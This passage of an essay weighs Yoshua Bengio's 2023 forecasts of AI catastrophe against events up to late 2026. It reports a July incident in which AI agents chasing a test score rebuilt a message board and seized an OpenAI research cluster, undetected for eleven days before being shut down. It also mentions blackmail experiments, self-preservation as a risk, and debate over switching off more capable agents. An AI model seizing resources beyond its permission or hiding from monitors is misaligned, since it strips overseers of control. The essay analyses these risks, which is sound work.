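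He also doubted that there would be any single moment when AI becomes as capable as people, because the systems are already far better than humans at some things and childlike at others. He is probably right, but this unevenness makes his 2023 forecast hard to score. If "a vast array of tasks" is read loosely, systems that meet his test for superhuman AI already exist, and his 95% interval began too late. A strict reading would exclude a model that falls short on more than half of ordinary freelance projects. Under either reading, he was much closer than he had been in 2022, and so far he seems to have expected slower progress than occurred.

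### What no event has tested

No catastrophe of the kind Bengio feared has occurred, but this is very weak evidence about whether he was right to fear one. Someone who believed in 2023 that the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years was 10%, spread evenly, would have put the chance of reaching December 2026 without one at about 96%. A complete sceptic would have put it at 100%. The absence of a catastrophe so far therefore favours the sceptic only very slightly. It is even weaker evidence against Bengio's own forecast, because he thought the most dangerous systems would probably arrive later.

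The break-in is some evidence about defences, the part of Bengio's risk formula on which most depended. Hugging Face cut the agents off after a few days, and OpenAI stopped the remaining runs once it noticed them. But OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had rebuilt their message board. By then they had also taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. These agents were not competent enough to prevent people from switching them off. The incident does not settle whether people could switch off agents much more competent than themselves, which Bengio and LeCun have argued about since 2019.

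METR (October 2026) reached a similar judgement in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. If METR is right, the lack of a catastrophe so far is not a reason to expect more capable models to be safe.

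In May 2023, Bengio thought the most obvious scenario was a person deliberately ordering a superhuman system to kill on a huge scale. That scenario also remains untested, as does his claim that a misaligned superhuman system would probably win a conflict with people. Researchers can build small versions of these situations, as they did with blackmail, but they cannot test the most important part without risking the catastrophe itself.

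### Bengio's outlook since 2023

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. In September 2026 it received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany.

Bengio was more cheerful at the start of 2026 mainly because that work had convinced him that AI without hidden goals is possible. He also told the podcast that he had spent some time anxious about what would happen to his children and grandchild, and felt better once he concentrated on what he could do about it. Neither reason has much to do with how the systems that companies were selling behaved. He had become more hopeful about a solution but was no less worried about the danger, since in the same interview he called self-preservation in AI probably the most catastrophic risk.

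By September Bengio sounded much more urgent. After the break-in, he told AFP, "People like me have been expecting this for a long time." He still described the destruction of humanity as an extreme outcome, and added that AI shutting down a banking system would also be "very, very serious."

In his speech to the Security Council on 23 September, Bengio named three global threats: catastrophic misuse (for example by terrorists), the concentration of power, and loss of control. He asked for compulsory liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents, in addition to the licences and proofs of safety he had wanted in 2023. The insurance is a useful addition because insurers have their own money at stake when they judge a risk, though none could pay for the worst outcomes he described.

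He told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", though he admitted in the same speech that the future "remains uncertain and debated". The incidents justify calling the dangers real, but they are weaker evidence that loss of control on a scale that threatens humanity is imminent, since the agents in July were trying to improve a test score and OpenAI stopped them.

His view of the companies had also changed. In April 2023 he had attributed the race to incentives that made it hard for a careful company to slow down alone. He now told the Council that the race was "the product of choices" and that the companies could slow down if they wanted to. The delays of 2026 suggest that he is right about short pauses, but his older argument still seems to fit long ones better. He partly conceded this by telling governments not to count on the companies.

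He compared the situation to a car speeding blindly into dense fog, with his children and grandson beside him. He was still optimistic, as he had been in January, and "confident we can create AI that demonstrably remains under our control". Two months later, on 24 November, CBS News described him as worried that society was not ready for what was coming.
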